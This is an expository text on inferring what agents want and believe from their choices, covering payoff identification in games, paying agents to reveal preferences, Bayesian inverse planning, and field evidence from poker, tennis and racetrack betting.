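Payoffs are hard to measure even when players' beliefs are accurate. Suppose a firm earns 10 in a market when its rival stays out and 2 when the rival enters. If the rival enters half the time, the firm expects 6 and behaves like a firm that earns 6 whatever the rival does. An observer can tell the two firms apart only if the rival's probability of entering changes. Liu and Lin (2026) calculate in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* that, with two market conditions and a rival with two actions, the observer needs to see at least three different rival strategies and two different sets of rules for how today's actions affect tomorrow's market.

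In principle, a rival who enters 50%, 50.1% and 50.2% of the time provides the three strategies needed. But Liu and Lin show that when the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, and even more if the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly.

Liu and Lin checked how much variation there was in data on American Airlines and Southwest from 241 routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data showed little of how American behaved without it. Even the best-measured payoff difference that depended on Southwest had an interval 52.7 units wide, while American's observed behaviour spanned only 8.9 units on the same scale. Liu and Lin estimate that narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

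### Keeping every payoff that fits

Barbara and colleagues estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with the observed play, rather than a single answer. Their procedure counts how often each player takes each action and finds every payoff table for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium. It describes this set with a list of linear inequalities. Someone who later learns more about the players can then rule out part of the set.

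They prove that this is impossible in general if the players are in an exact equilibrium. Suppose a player always calls in some situation. Calling must be worth at least as much to her as folding, and possibly far more. Now suppose she instead folds once in a million hands. In an exact equilibrium, a player uses two actions only if they are equally good, so calling and folding must be worth exactly the same. These two sets of payoffs are very different, but an observer who watched a thousand hands would probably see only calls in either case.

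The observer can get around this by assuming that players take every action they ever use with at least some minimum probability, or by allowing for players who fall slightly short of the best response. In the second case, a very rare fold no longer implies that the two actions are equally good. Barbara and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed then grows with n/(ε²t), where n is the number of actions, ε is the permitted error in the payoffs and t is how far short the players may fall. Halving ε takes about four times as many observations, and halving t takes about twice as many. They also prove that no method can do substantially better when ε is small.

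With enough data, then, the observer can learn exactly which payoffs he can't rule out. The table of zeros is always among them.

### Finding the payment that changes an action

An observer who can change the payoffs can also measure how strongly a player prefers one action to another. Suppose a player prefers folding to calling, and the observer offers her money to call. The payment at which she switches equals the difference in value between the two actions.

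Suppose the difference is 30 chips, and the mediator knows only that it lies between 0 and 100. He offers her 50 and she calls, so the difference is below 50. He offers 25 and she folds. He then offers 37.5 and 31.25, and she calls both times. He offers about 28.1 and she folds. After these five offers, he knows the switching payment is between about 28 and 31.

This works if she responds immediately to each offer. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider players who are still learning and may respond slowly. They assume only that the players have "no regret". A player's regret is how much more she would have earned by taking the best single action throughout, and "no regret" means that her average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below. A player who has so far earned much more than any single action would have earned her can play badly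 for a long time and still meet this condition, so her response to a new offer may reveal nothing.

Their solution is to treat setting the payments as a game against the player. After each round, the mediator lowers the payment for the actions the player just used and raises it for the others, keeping the total fixed. The player looks for the action that earns the most, and these changes keep removing its advantage. On average, the payments approach the point where every action is equally attractive to her, and the mediator doesn't need to know how she learns. In the example, the payment for calling would end up 30 chips higher than the payment for folding.

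When there are several players, the mediator pays all but one of them to stick to chosen actions while he tests the remaining player. He also signals to each player which test is under way, and assumes that the players have no regret under each signal separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows as a power of the number of action combinations, divided by ε². The mediator can learn only how a player's payoffs differ between her own actions, because a bonus that she receives whatever she does would not affect her choices.

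In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) make the search for a switching payment reliable for slow learners. Each test has its own label, called a context, and the players treat every new context as a fresh problem. Starting from a range of 0 to 100, the mediator tests payments of 25 and 75, each over a long run of rounds. If the player calls in at least three quarters of the rounds, the mediator concludes that the switching payment is at most the tested payment plus a margin for error. If she calls in a quarter or fewer, he concludes that it is at least the tested payment minus the margin. Any result in between leaves the range unchanged.

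In the example, she has to call most of the time at 75. An offer of 25 is too close to 30 to guarantee a clear result, but Yorulmaz and Başar prove that at least one of the two tests always gives a clear result. The first margin is about 8 chips, so at worst the range shrinks to between 0 and 83. Each further step removes at least another sixth.

A precise estimate takes many rounds, however. Even for a player who learns as quickly as the analysis allows, the first two tests take 256 rounds each. Once the range is about one chip wide, a single test can take more than two million rounds.

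### Payments when cards are hidden

Yorulmaz and Başar also extend the method to games with private information, which Zhang and colleagues had left for future work. A finished hand shows what the players did in the situations that arose, but not what they would have done in others, and some situations rarely arise. The mediator therefore chooses a complete plan for every player and pays them to follow it, except in the one situation he is testing. He then counts only the hands that reach that situation and in which everyone otherwise follows the plan.

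From this, the mediator learns the differences between the conditional continuation values of the player's actions. An action's conditional continuation value is the average utility it leads to, over all the cards the other player might hold, given that the player has reached her information set and everyone follows the plan from then on. The mediator has to know the rules and the odds of each deal, but not what anyone wants.

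As before, halving the error takes about four times as many hands, apart from logarithmic factors. If a situation arises half as often, the guarantee also requires about four times as many hands. The number of searches grows quickly with the size of the game because the mediator has to repeat them for different combinations of plans. In Kuhn poker, each player has 64 possible plans, which make 4,096 combinations, and Yorulmaz and Başar's formula gives an upper limit of 98,304 searches.

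They use the learned values to recommend actions to the players and steer them towards the equilibrium the mediator likes best. After T rounds, the players' departures from the intended play and the mediator's shortfall both shrink roughly as T^(−1/4), and the average payment shrinks as T^(−1/8). Halving the average payment therefore takes about 256 times as many rounds.

They tested the whole procedure on Kuhn poker in ten simulated runs, with a standard regret-minimising algorithm controlling the players. All three measures fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds, after an unsettled start. The published curves show how well the steering worked, not how close the learned values came to the true ones.

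### What a payment would reveal about Alice

Suppose a mediator offers Alice money to call Bob's bet. As before, she can win 150 or lose 50. If she wants money and thinks she has a 15% chance of winning, she values a call at −20. If she wants to lose and thinks she has a 35% chance of winning, she also values it at −20. If she values the mediator's money equally in both cases, she switches from folding to calling at the same payment, 20. The payment measures the value she expects from calling, which combines her belief with her aim.

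The mediator could learn more by making the payment depend on the result. A payment the player gets only if she calls and wins has to be larger, because she discounts it by her chance of winning.

| | Wants money, 15% chance of winning | Wants to lose, 35% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Switching payment for any call | 20 | 20 |
| Switching payment if paid only when she wins | 133 | 57 |
| Switching payment if paid only when she loses | 24 | 31 |

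Dividing 20 by 133 gives the first Alice's belief, and dividing 20 by 57 gives the second's. Once the mediator knows her belief, he can work out which of the two aims she has. But a payment that depends on the result is a bet, so it has the same weakness as Mr. Smith's bets. The calculation is correct only if Alice values the mediator's money equally whether she beats Bob or loses to him, and an Alice who hopes to take him home may well value it differently in the two cases.

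The methods of Zhang and colleagues and of Yorulmaz and Başar deal with belief differently, by assuming that players have no regret. A player who meets the same situation thousands of times and has no regret can't keep losing money because of a false belief. In the long run, she must act as if she knew the true odds. If players with Alice's cards win 60% of the time, a call is worth 70 to the Alice who wants money and −70 to the one who wants to lose. A flat payment for calling would then distinguish them, because only the second would need it. But this works because the assumption has removed any difference between what Alice believes and what is true.

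Even then, the mediator would know what a call is worth to her, but not how much she values winning and losing separately. A call could be worth 70 to a player who values winning at 150 and losing at −50, or to one who values winning at 50 and losing at 100 and would therefore rather lose the showdown. To tell these two players apart, he would have to test a hand with different odds, such as one she knew she couldn't lose.

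The no-regret assumption is reasonable for many learning algorithms, but less so for a person who plays a few hundred hands. Carol doesn't see the cards she folds against, so she may never find out that she is wrong about bluffs. If she kept folding her Queens, she would have regret, and the proofs would not apply to her. A mediator who relied on the proofs anyway would have to pay her to call, and would wrongly conclude that she is like Dave.

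## Experiments on how people infer beliefs and desires together

A mediator who pays poker players may need thousands of rounds to learn how much they value a call, but people who watch a stranger for a few seconds often form a view of both what she wants and what she expects to find. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Since about 2009, cognitive scientists have studied it by writing programs that infer beliefs and desires from movement, then checking whether people reach the same conclusions.

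The best-known of these programs is the Bayesian theory of mind model, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum presented in 2011. In 2017, they and Julian Jara-Ettinger published a fuller account, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*.

The model starts with an agent moving around a map. At each step the agent sees whatever is in its line of sight, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans its next move by weighing the value of what it might reach against the effort of getting there. Its choices are noisily rational. Computer scientists call the agent's problem a partially observable Markov decision process, which is the decision process described earlier except that the agent sees only part of the state.

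The observer in the model sees the whole map and the agent's path. It considers many possible agents, each with its own initial beliefs and desires, and calculates how likely each would be to take that path. Bayes' rule then gives

P(beliefs, desires | path) ∝ P(path | beliefs, desires, map) × P(beliefs, desires).

This inference is called inverse planning, because it runs the agent's planning backwards.

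### The student and the food trucks

In Baker and colleagues' main example, a graduate student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, which has two parking spots for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

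People who watch this think he likes Mexican food best and hoped to find it, even though the scene has no Mexican truck.

The path supports this conclusion because it contains two decisions. The student makes the second after looking behind the building, so the observer knows what he believes. He chooses Korean food over Lebanese, so he prefers Korean. He makes the first decision without knowing what is in the far spot. Walking on takes effort, which is worthwhile only if he might find something he likes more than Korean food. He likes Lebanese food less, and an empty spot offers no lunch, so he must be hoping for Mexican.

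An example with invented numbers shows how strong the inference is. Suppose his favourite food is worth 20 to him, his second choice 10 and his last choice nothing. Walking around the building subtracts 4, whether he then eats there or comes back. He may rank the foods in any of six orders, and he may expect the far spot to hold the Mexican truck, the Lebanese truck or nothing, which makes 18 pairs of belief and desire. He gives the possibility he expects an 80% chance and each of the other two 10%.

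If he ranks Mexican first and Korean second, and expects the Mexican truck, looking gains him 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4 on average. With the same tastes and either of the other beliefs, looking loses him 3. If Korean food is his favourite, looking always loses him 4. If he prefers Lebanese food to Korean, he won't turn back when he finds the Lebanese truck. So if he never makes a mistake, only one of the 18 pairs produces the path. Suppose instead that he sometimes makes mistakes, with a sensitivity α of 1, and that the observer starts with all the pairs equally likely. Seeing the path then raises the probability of that pair from about 6% to 83%, and the observer is 91% sure that Mexican is his favourite and 86% sure that he expected to find it.

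The observer can infer from the path how the student ranks the trucks and that he thought the Mexican truck might be there, but still can't tell how strong the belief or the desire was. Looking is worthwhile if the student's probability of finding the Mexican truck, multiplied by how much more he would enjoy Mexican food than Korean, is greater than 4. An 80% chance of something 10 better and a 40% chance of something 20 better both give 8, so either would lead him to look.

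### How closely the model matched people's judgements

For the 2011 paper, 16 people watched more than 70 short scenes of this kind. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how likely he had thought it was, before setting out, that each truck was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of their model and two simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and predictions rose and fell exactly together.

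| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student already knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student has beliefs but never updates them from what he sees | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The simpler models differ from the full one only in how they treat beliefs, but they also predict people's judgements about desires much less well. This is good evidence that people infer beliefs and desires together.

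Even the full model fits judgements about beliefs less well than judgements about desires, probably in part because a path gives less evidence about beliefs. If Korean food is a student's favourite and he stops at the Korean truck, he may have expected anything in the far spot. The question about beliefs was also harder to answer, since people had to rate what he believed before he looked while knowing what was really there.

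### False beliefs and temptation

The student with the food trucks doesn't know everything, but he plans well. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) also modeled agents who plan badly, like the earlier one who joined a gym but never exercised. These agents discount a reward d steps away by a factor such as 1/(1 + d).

The agents walk around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. In one scene, an agent follows the shortest route to the café but goes into the donut store along the way instead. This looks odd whatever she prefers, because the other donut store was closer to where she started.

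Suppose a donut is worth 6 as soon as she arrives and the café is worth 14 one step after she arrives. The first donut store is three steps away, the second is four and the café is five. At the start, the nearer donut is worth 6/4 = 1.5 to her and the café 14/7 = 2, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second donut store, the donut is worth 6 and the café only 14/3, or about 4.7, so she gives in. Evans and colleagues call her a Naive agent because she doesn't foresee giving in. A Sophisticated agent with the same tastes foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the donuts. If the detour adds two steps, the café is worth 14/9, or about 1.6, at the start, which is still more than the nearer donut.

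The program jointly infers what the agent wants, which places she believes are open, how steeply she discounts, whether she foresees her own lapses and how noisy her choices are. It often finds several good explanations for one path. For example, if a walker takes the long route to the café when the noodle shop is closed, she may be avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The more confident she was that it was open, the more strongly the path suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the path gives no evidence of how much she likes them.

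Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew all about the restaurants and saw two earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for the donut stop and avoiding temptation as the best for the detour. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that information, and they mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. One wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location". The program and the participants agreed on which three of four types of explanation were most likely, though this is a fairly easy test to pass.

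In the third experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once. A program that ignored temptation would infer that the agent preferred donuts. The full program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants judged that it did, with a margin of error of seven points. That margin includes an even split, so the result doesn't show that most people would favor the café, but it does show that many participants weren't just counting choices.

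The second experiment is the most relevant to Alice. When people didn't know what the walker knew, they disagreed about why she took her route, and the inferences made by Evans and colleagues' program were uncertain in much the same way.

### What the inference depends on

The food-truck inference needs at least four things that Alice's observer lacks or has to assume.

The observer knows what the student can see from each point on the path. A similar task in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) shows how much this matters. An agent walks towards a Japanese restaurant until he can see whether it is open, then turns back and eats at a Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, he probably likes Japanese food best. If it is open, the same steps don't fit any strong preference. An observer who didn't know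 when the agent could first see the restaurant couldn't tell how much of the walk was a search and how much was a change of mind.

In the poker example, the observer knows that Alice can't see Bob's cards, but not what she concludes from his confidence. Alice also makes her single call without seeing what is hidden, whereas the student gets to look behind the building. A glimpse of Bob's cards would give her a similar chance, and paying a few chips for it would also suggest that she had been unsure.

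Movement also has to take effort. If walking took no effort in the numerical example, a student who loved Korean food could look behind the building out of curiosity. The probability that Mexican was his favourite would fall from 91% to 45%, and the probability that he expected to find it would fall from 86% to 37%, barely above the observer's initial 33%. Alice's call costs 50 chips if she loses, but the observer can't treat this as a cost in the same way, because an Alice who wants to please Bob wants to lose the chips.

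The student's possible desires are limited to three kinds of food. If he might also enjoy the walk, or hope to meet a friend behind the building, he could have kept walking no matter what he expected to find there. The poker hand is puzzling because Alice might want to lose.

The model also assumes that the student is fairly rational and that his tastes don't change during the walk. Rationality is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and without it the path would fit the opposite desires equally well.

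For the food trucks, researchers wrote all of this into the model by hand. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out that every such model so far describes a particular agent doing a particular task. They suggest that a person's general theory of mind is more like a programming language, with basic terms such as "knows" and "wants", in which the person can write a new model for each situation. This could explain how people interpret so many different situations. But to write a program about Alice, someone would still have to decide what she might want and how she interprets Bob's confidence, using knowledge that the language itself doesn't contain.

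### What agreement between observers shows

The student is a figure in an animation, so there is no fact about what he wanted for lunch. The correlation of 0.90 measures how well the model reproduces people's judgments about him. It is strong evidence that people assume he is something like a rational agent with limited sight, and that they largely share these assumptions.

A program's match with people's judgements is much weaker evidence that those judgements about real people are true. If a hundred viewers watched Alice call a bet, nearly all of them might agree that she wanted the money and expected to win. They would agree because they assume that poker players want money. If she wanted to lose, they would be wrong, and a program that matched their judgements perfectly would be wrong too.

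People's assumptions about one another are presumably right fairly often, or they would find it hard to cooperate or trade. But this mainly supports their judgements about ordinary situations with familiar motives. Evans and colleagues use human judgement as their standard because people have practice with simple everyday choices, and they list finding an alternative standard as a priority for further work. To test whether an inference is true, researchers need agents whose beliefs and desires they already know.

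### Machines that infer beliefs and desires from movement

Simulations provide agents whose beliefs and desires are known, because the programmer sets them. In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people walking around a real campus map with 3,185 locations. They trained a neural network with three layers, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, to predict where each person was going. A quarter of the way along a route, the network's Brier score (a measure of error in probabilities, where zero is perfect) was 0.10, compared with 0.86 for the next best system.

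Removing layers made the predictions worse, but that doesn't mean the layers represented beliefs and desires. The network was trained only to predict destinations and reconstruct its inputs. The simulated people had favourite destinations and took the shortest path to them, with no uncertainty about the campus, so there were no hidden beliefs for the first layer to represent. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers are not tied to actual mental states.

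*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, presents a system that addresses this problem directly. The team simulated people who visit 24 places, such as cafés and gyms. On each trip, a person picks an activity, then a place for it from those he believes are open. All the places are open, but some people believe that a few are closed. The simulator records everyone's true preferences and beliefs, and the team used these records to train the system. During testing, the team gave it only a person's path so far and some of his earlier trips.

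The system looks for false beliefs by comparing a person's usual habits with his recent trips. If he normally goes to one café but has stopped, he may think it has closed. This works in the simulation because people's preferences never change. A real person might have become bored with the café, which would explain the same trips equally well.

Halfway along a route, the system identified the destination 36% of the time, and at the end 56% of the time. A Bayesian planner with a good approximation of how the simulator chooses routes scored 35% and 93%. The system also estimated preferences reasonably well, but it was much worse at inferring beliefs. It correctly judged whether people believed a place was open or closed for 76% of places. Marking every place as open would have been right about 85% of the time, because people believed only about 13% to 16% of places were closed.

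Doering and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score, which combines the share of places people believed were closed that the system found with the share of its "closed" labels that were correct. The system scored 33% during validation and 39% in the main test, while marking every place as closed would score about 24%. When they simulated people with many more false beliefs, the system's score rose to 52%, which they see as a sign that it had mainly lacked examples of false beliefs. But marking every place as closed would score about 46% in that test, so the system's advantage over this crude guess shrank.

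Without the belief estimates, the system predicted destinations about as well as the full version, within one percentage point. The team also edited the estimates halfway along the route. Changing the estimate of what a person wanted to do raised the total predicted probability of places for the new activity by 13 to 34 percentage points. Changing the belief estimate so that the person thought their actual destination was closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, although a simulated person would never set out for a place they believed was closed.

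Other recent systems use language models to generate the hypotheses that researchers used to list by hand. In the restaurant task, Gelpí and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, propose 20 hypotheses about what the agent likes. The model estimated how likely the agent's moves would be under each hypothesis, and the program applied Bayes' rule. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, this method gave the expected ranking (Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican) a probability of 48%, compared with 1% when GPT-4o answered directly. The prompt already specified what the agent could see and that restaurants were almost always open, so the method mainly had to infer desires.

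The same method, with GPT-4, answered 67.5% of questions correctly on a test about people searching for objects in an apartment. Human participants scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 34%. On questions where the person searching had a false belief, the method scored only 47%, while human participants scored 77%.

In *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) let the program choose which mental states to include. The program starts with a simple model and adds another mental state, such as a belief or a goal, if the gain in certainty outweighs the extra complexity. This is a sensible way to save computation, but leaving out a possible explanation can also increase certainty. For Alice, a model that assumes she wants money gives a confident answer about her belief. Treating her aim as unknown would make that answer less certain, so the rule would not favor doing so.

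Doering and colleagues make "no claim of unsupervised identifiability", meaning that they don't claim anyone could recover these beliefs and desires from movement alone, without the simulator's records. Records of real journeys don't include travelers' beliefs and desires, so the researchers suggest looking for events that reveal a change in belief. If passengers start avoiding a station only after an announcement that it has closed, the timing suggests that their beliefs changed rather than their tastes.

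## Real choices in which beliefs are known, measured or fixed

A simulator records what its simulated people believe, but no such record exists for real gamblers or athletes. Economists who study real choices therefore look for situations where they already know either the person's beliefs or her preferences, or can measure one of them separately. They can infer how a player feels about a gamble from her choice if she can see the exact odds, and they can infer what she expects if they know what she is trying to achieve.

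### Odds on the screen

In August 2019, the poker site PokerStars began offering insurance to players who had no betting decisions left in a hand. Once a player has bet all her money and a single opponent has matched it, both turn their cards face up and the site deals the rest of the board. The screen shows the size of the pot and each player's chance of winning it. Each player has 12 seconds to choose between waiting for the cards and taking a guaranteed payment, which equals her chance of winning times the pot, minus a 1% fee.

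In *Skewness Preferences*, Dertwinkel-Kalt, Kasinger and Schneider (2024) studied 4,450,585 of these choices, made by 83,219 players of Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards each. In one example, the pot holds $2.79. The player who is behind has a 20% chance of winning it and can take $0.55 instead. Her opponent has an 80% chance and can take $2.21.

The two gambles have the same variance, because one player wins exactly when the other loses, but they have opposite skewness. Compared with the safe payment, the player who is behind will probably lose a little and might gain a lot (positive skewness), while her opponent will probably gain a little and might lose a lot (negative skewness).

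Players took the safe payment in 20.0% of cases when their gamble had negative skewness and 14.2% when it had positive skewness. The overall rate was 17.1%. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues also compared gambles with the same average payout and variance, and found that an increase of one standard deviation in skewness made players 2.3 percentage points less likely to take the payment. Variance, the usual measure of risk, made almost no difference.

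Some of this may be reluctance to accept a certain loss. A player who is behind has usually put more into the pot than the safe payment would return, while a player who is ahead has usually put in less. The two explanations can be distinguished when other players have put money into the pot and then folded, because the safe payment can then be a gain even for a player who is behind. When Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of skewness fell from 2.3 points to 0.9. The remaining effect is small, but with so many choices it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

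A taste for skewness is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. A player who takes $2.21 instead of an 80% chance of $2.79 accepts slightly less than the gamble is worth on average, so she dislikes risk. If she turns down a safe payment slightly below the gamble's average value when her chance of winning is 20%, she no longer seems to dislike risk enough to give up the difference. A utility curve of the right shape could produce both choices for one size of pot. But Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues prove that no curve can do so for every size of pot if she always switches between the safe payment and the gamble at the same odds.

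This design avoids the main problem in Alice's hand. Suppose a screen had shown Alice a 20% chance of winning, and she had turned down a safe payment. An observer could not explain her choice by supposing that something in Bob's manner had convinced her the chance was 40%, because Bob's cards would be face up and neither player could do anything more to affect the result.

The observer still has to assume that the player believes the odds shown on the screen. She may feel lucky or suspect the site of rigging the deal. The results for different groups give mixed evidence. The effect was 3.3 points among players with many showdowns and 1.3 among those with few, which makes simple confusion about the odds a less likely explanation. But among players who had played many hands, the effect was about 5 points for those who had lost money overall and only about 1 point for those who had made money.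 The losing players may enjoy the thrill of a long shot, or they may not quite believe the odds.

As Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues point out in a 2022 version of the study, poker may also attract people who like risk more than most people do, because the average player loses about nine cents a hand as a result of the site's fees.

### Play after wins and losses

Earlier studies of poker looked at ordinary hands, where players can't see each other's cards. Smith, Levere and Kurtzman (2009), in *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses*, found that experienced players became less cautious after losing a big pot, apparently hoping to win the money back. Eil and Lien (2014), in *Staying ahead and getting even*, found that frequent online players played longer and more aggressively when they were behind in a session and took less risk when they were ahead.

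Both studies interpret this as a change in attitude to risk. On this account, a player who is behind wants so much to get back to even that he accepts bets he would otherwise refuse. But his beliefs could have changed instead. Suppose he needs a 25% chance of winning to make a call worthwhile. Early on, he folds a weak hand because he gives it a 20% chance. After losing a big pot, he calls with a similar hand. He may now be willing to gamble at 20%, or he may have decided that his opponents bluff more than he thought and that his chance is 30%. He may also expect them to treat him differently now that they have seen him lose. As Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues note, these expectations affect how people play, and researchers can't observe them.

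Decisions to stop playing have a similar problem. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, gives the example of a player who wins all of a weak opponent's chips. The opponent leaves, and the player leaves too because the table is no longer profitable. If the player had lost, the weak opponent might have stayed, and then the player would have stayed too. An observer who saw only the results and the departures would think that the player liked to quit while he was ahead.

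Lambrecht reduces this problem by studying one-on-one matches on PokerStars. Each match ends when one player has all the chips, and the next is against someone new, so a player learns nothing about his next opponent from his last result. Even here, many players' decisions to stop depended on whether they were ahead or behind. More skilled players were more likely to stop when ahead and keep playing when behind, although they played worse while chasing their losses.

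But a player's beliefs may still change even when he faces new opponents. After three losses, he may conclude that he is tired and should stop, or that he has been unlucky and is still the better player. A skilled player has more reason to believe he was unlucky, so what looks like a refusal to quit while behind might partly be justified confidence.

### Assuming that tennis players want to win

An observer can also assume the aim and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players compete for a lot of money and fame, so it is reasonable to assume that they want to win. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used this assumption in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* to infer what top players believe about their own serves.

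In tennis, one player serves throughout a game, which ends when someone has won at least four points and leads by at least two. The server has two attempts to start each point, and can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If he won more often with one direction than with the others, he should use it more, and a receiver who noticed would start to guard against it. In equilibrium, every direction the server uses must give him the same chance of winning.

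Anderson and colleagues took serve directions from the Match Charting Project, a public database that volunteers compile from professional matches. They first estimated how often a serve in each direction landed in, and how often the server then won the point. They let both rates depend on where the server had aimed his previous first serve to the same side of the court, since repeating a direction might help either player. For most pairs of players, some directions did better than others.

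Anderson and colleagues then asked what a server would have to believe for his serves to make sense. Suppose he serves left half the time and right half the time. If he wants to win, he must think the two are about equally good, since otherwise he would favour the better one. If he wins 60% of points when he serves left and 50% when he serves right, he is wrong. His serves alone don't show exactly what he believes, because he would mix them the same way whether he thought both directions won 55% of points or 30%. So they looked for the probabilities that best explained his serves and their results together, which keeps his inferred beliefs as close to the real results as his choices allow. Rawat and Rust (Rust co-wrote both works) note that the method needs restrictions on the form of the beliefs as well as a known aim.

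"Wanting to win" is also ambiguous. A server might plan for the whole service game, consider only the current point, or consider only the current serve and ignore that he may get a second. Each aim implies different beliefs. The table gives the percentage of service games that servers win on hard courts.

| | Actual result | Implied by his beliefs, if he aims to win each point | Implied by his beliefs, if he plans for the whole game | With the best choice of directions |
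|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal serving to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% | 88% |
| Nadal serving to Djokovic | 71% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Murray serving to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% | 87% |

If Rafael Nadal was planning for the whole game against Roger Federer, he must have thought he would win only 64% of his service games, when he actually won 79%. Anderson and colleagues consider this too pessimistic to be plausible. Of the ten pairs they studied most closely, the aim of winning each point fitted four best, winning each serve fitted three, and winning the whole game fitted one. A purely descriptive model fitted the other two better than any of these aims.

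Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers choose well given what they believe, but have false beliefs about which serves work. A server who thought only about the current point but knew the true probabilities would do almost as well as one who planned for the whole game. The gains in the last column look large partly because tennis scoring magnifies a small advantage on each point. A server who wins 50% of points wins 50% of his service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins about 62%. Anderson and colleagues found gains for all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface they tested. They don't recommend that players switch to the best directions they calculated, since receivers would eventually notice.

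In *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (2023), Gauriot, Page and Wooders found much less to correct. Across nearly half a million serves in 3,000 matches, men's results fit equilibrium remarkably closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute the difference largely to their allowance for earlier serves. They could reject equal chances of winning a point for nine of the ten pairs with that allowance, but for only two without it. However, for most pairs they found no clear evidence that earlier serves affected results, so it is uncertain how much of the gain is real. It seems unlikely that Nadal could have won 92% of his service games against Novak Djokovic just by aiming differently. Anderson and colleagues checked their strategies against 500 random sets of probabilities, but centred these on the same estimates, so any error in those estimates could carry over.

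### A taste for long rallies

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses data from the same project but makes nearly the opposite assumption. He studies how much risk players take with their serves, not where they aim. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, while a safe one leads to more rallies. Many players serve more safely than they should if they only want to win points. Dupuy assumes that they know their chances and choose perfectly, so he concludes that they also want something else, and suggests that they enjoy winning rallies.

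Suppose a risky second serve wins 51% of points (20% outright and 31% after a rally), and a safe one wins 50% (10% outright and 40% after a rally). A player who uses the safe serve may value a point won after a rally over 11% more than one won outright, which makes up for the lost percentage point. She would serve the same way if she cared only about winning points and wrongly thought that the safe serve won 52% of them.

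Dupuy estimates that 119 of 151 tennis players put extra weight on winning rallies, and the estimate is statistically significant for 76 of them. A player who gave up this preference would win about 0.4 percentage points more of their points on serve. That would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

These costs may come from enjoying tennis or from misjudging it, and Dupuy's supporting evidence fits either explanation. He notes that servers win about 45% of their points with serves that the receiver fails to return, yet top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies from the back of the court. He takes this as a sign that they like rallies. But players who overestimate how much rallies matter for winning would also train this way, and Anderson and colleagues think players make this sort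 of mistake.

So one study treats as known an aim that the other treats as unknown. Assuming that players only want to win is probably a good approximation, but both studies leave so little behaviour unexplained that even a mild preference for rallies or for a particular serve could explain some of it.

### Combination bets at the racetrack

Racetrack bettors lose money on average, and they lose the most on long shots, the horses least likely to win. They may love risk and willingly pay for a small chance of a big win, or they may overestimate the chances of unlikely winners. Bets on a single horse, taken alone, fit both explanations equally well.

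Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias*, separated the explanations by also looking at exactas, bets on which horses will finish first and second, in order. Each explanation can be fitted to the prices of bets on single horses and then used to predict exacta prices.

Suppose a favourite has a 1 in 4 chance of winning and a winning $1 ticket pays $3.60, for an average return of 90 cents. A long shot has a 1 in 16 chance and pays $12, for an average return of 75 cents. An exacta is a bet on which horses will come first and second, in that order. If the first horse has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, and the second has a 1 in 4 chance of coming second when the first wins, the exacta also has a 1 in 16 chance of paying.

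If bettors know the odds and love risk, the exacta is the same gamble to them as the long shot, so it should also pay $12. If they instead care only about average winnings but misjudge the odds, they bet on the favourite as if it had a 1 in 3.6 chance and on the long shot as if it had a 1 in 12 chance. Someone who judges the exacta one horse at a time will then make the small error about the favourite twice and give the exacta a 1 in 12.96 chance (3.6 × 3.6), so it should pay $12.96.

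| | True chance | Pays, if bettors love risk | Pays, if bettors misjudge odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite to win | 1 in 4 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
| Long shot to win | 1 in 16 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Exacta | 1 in 16 | $12.00 | $12.96 |

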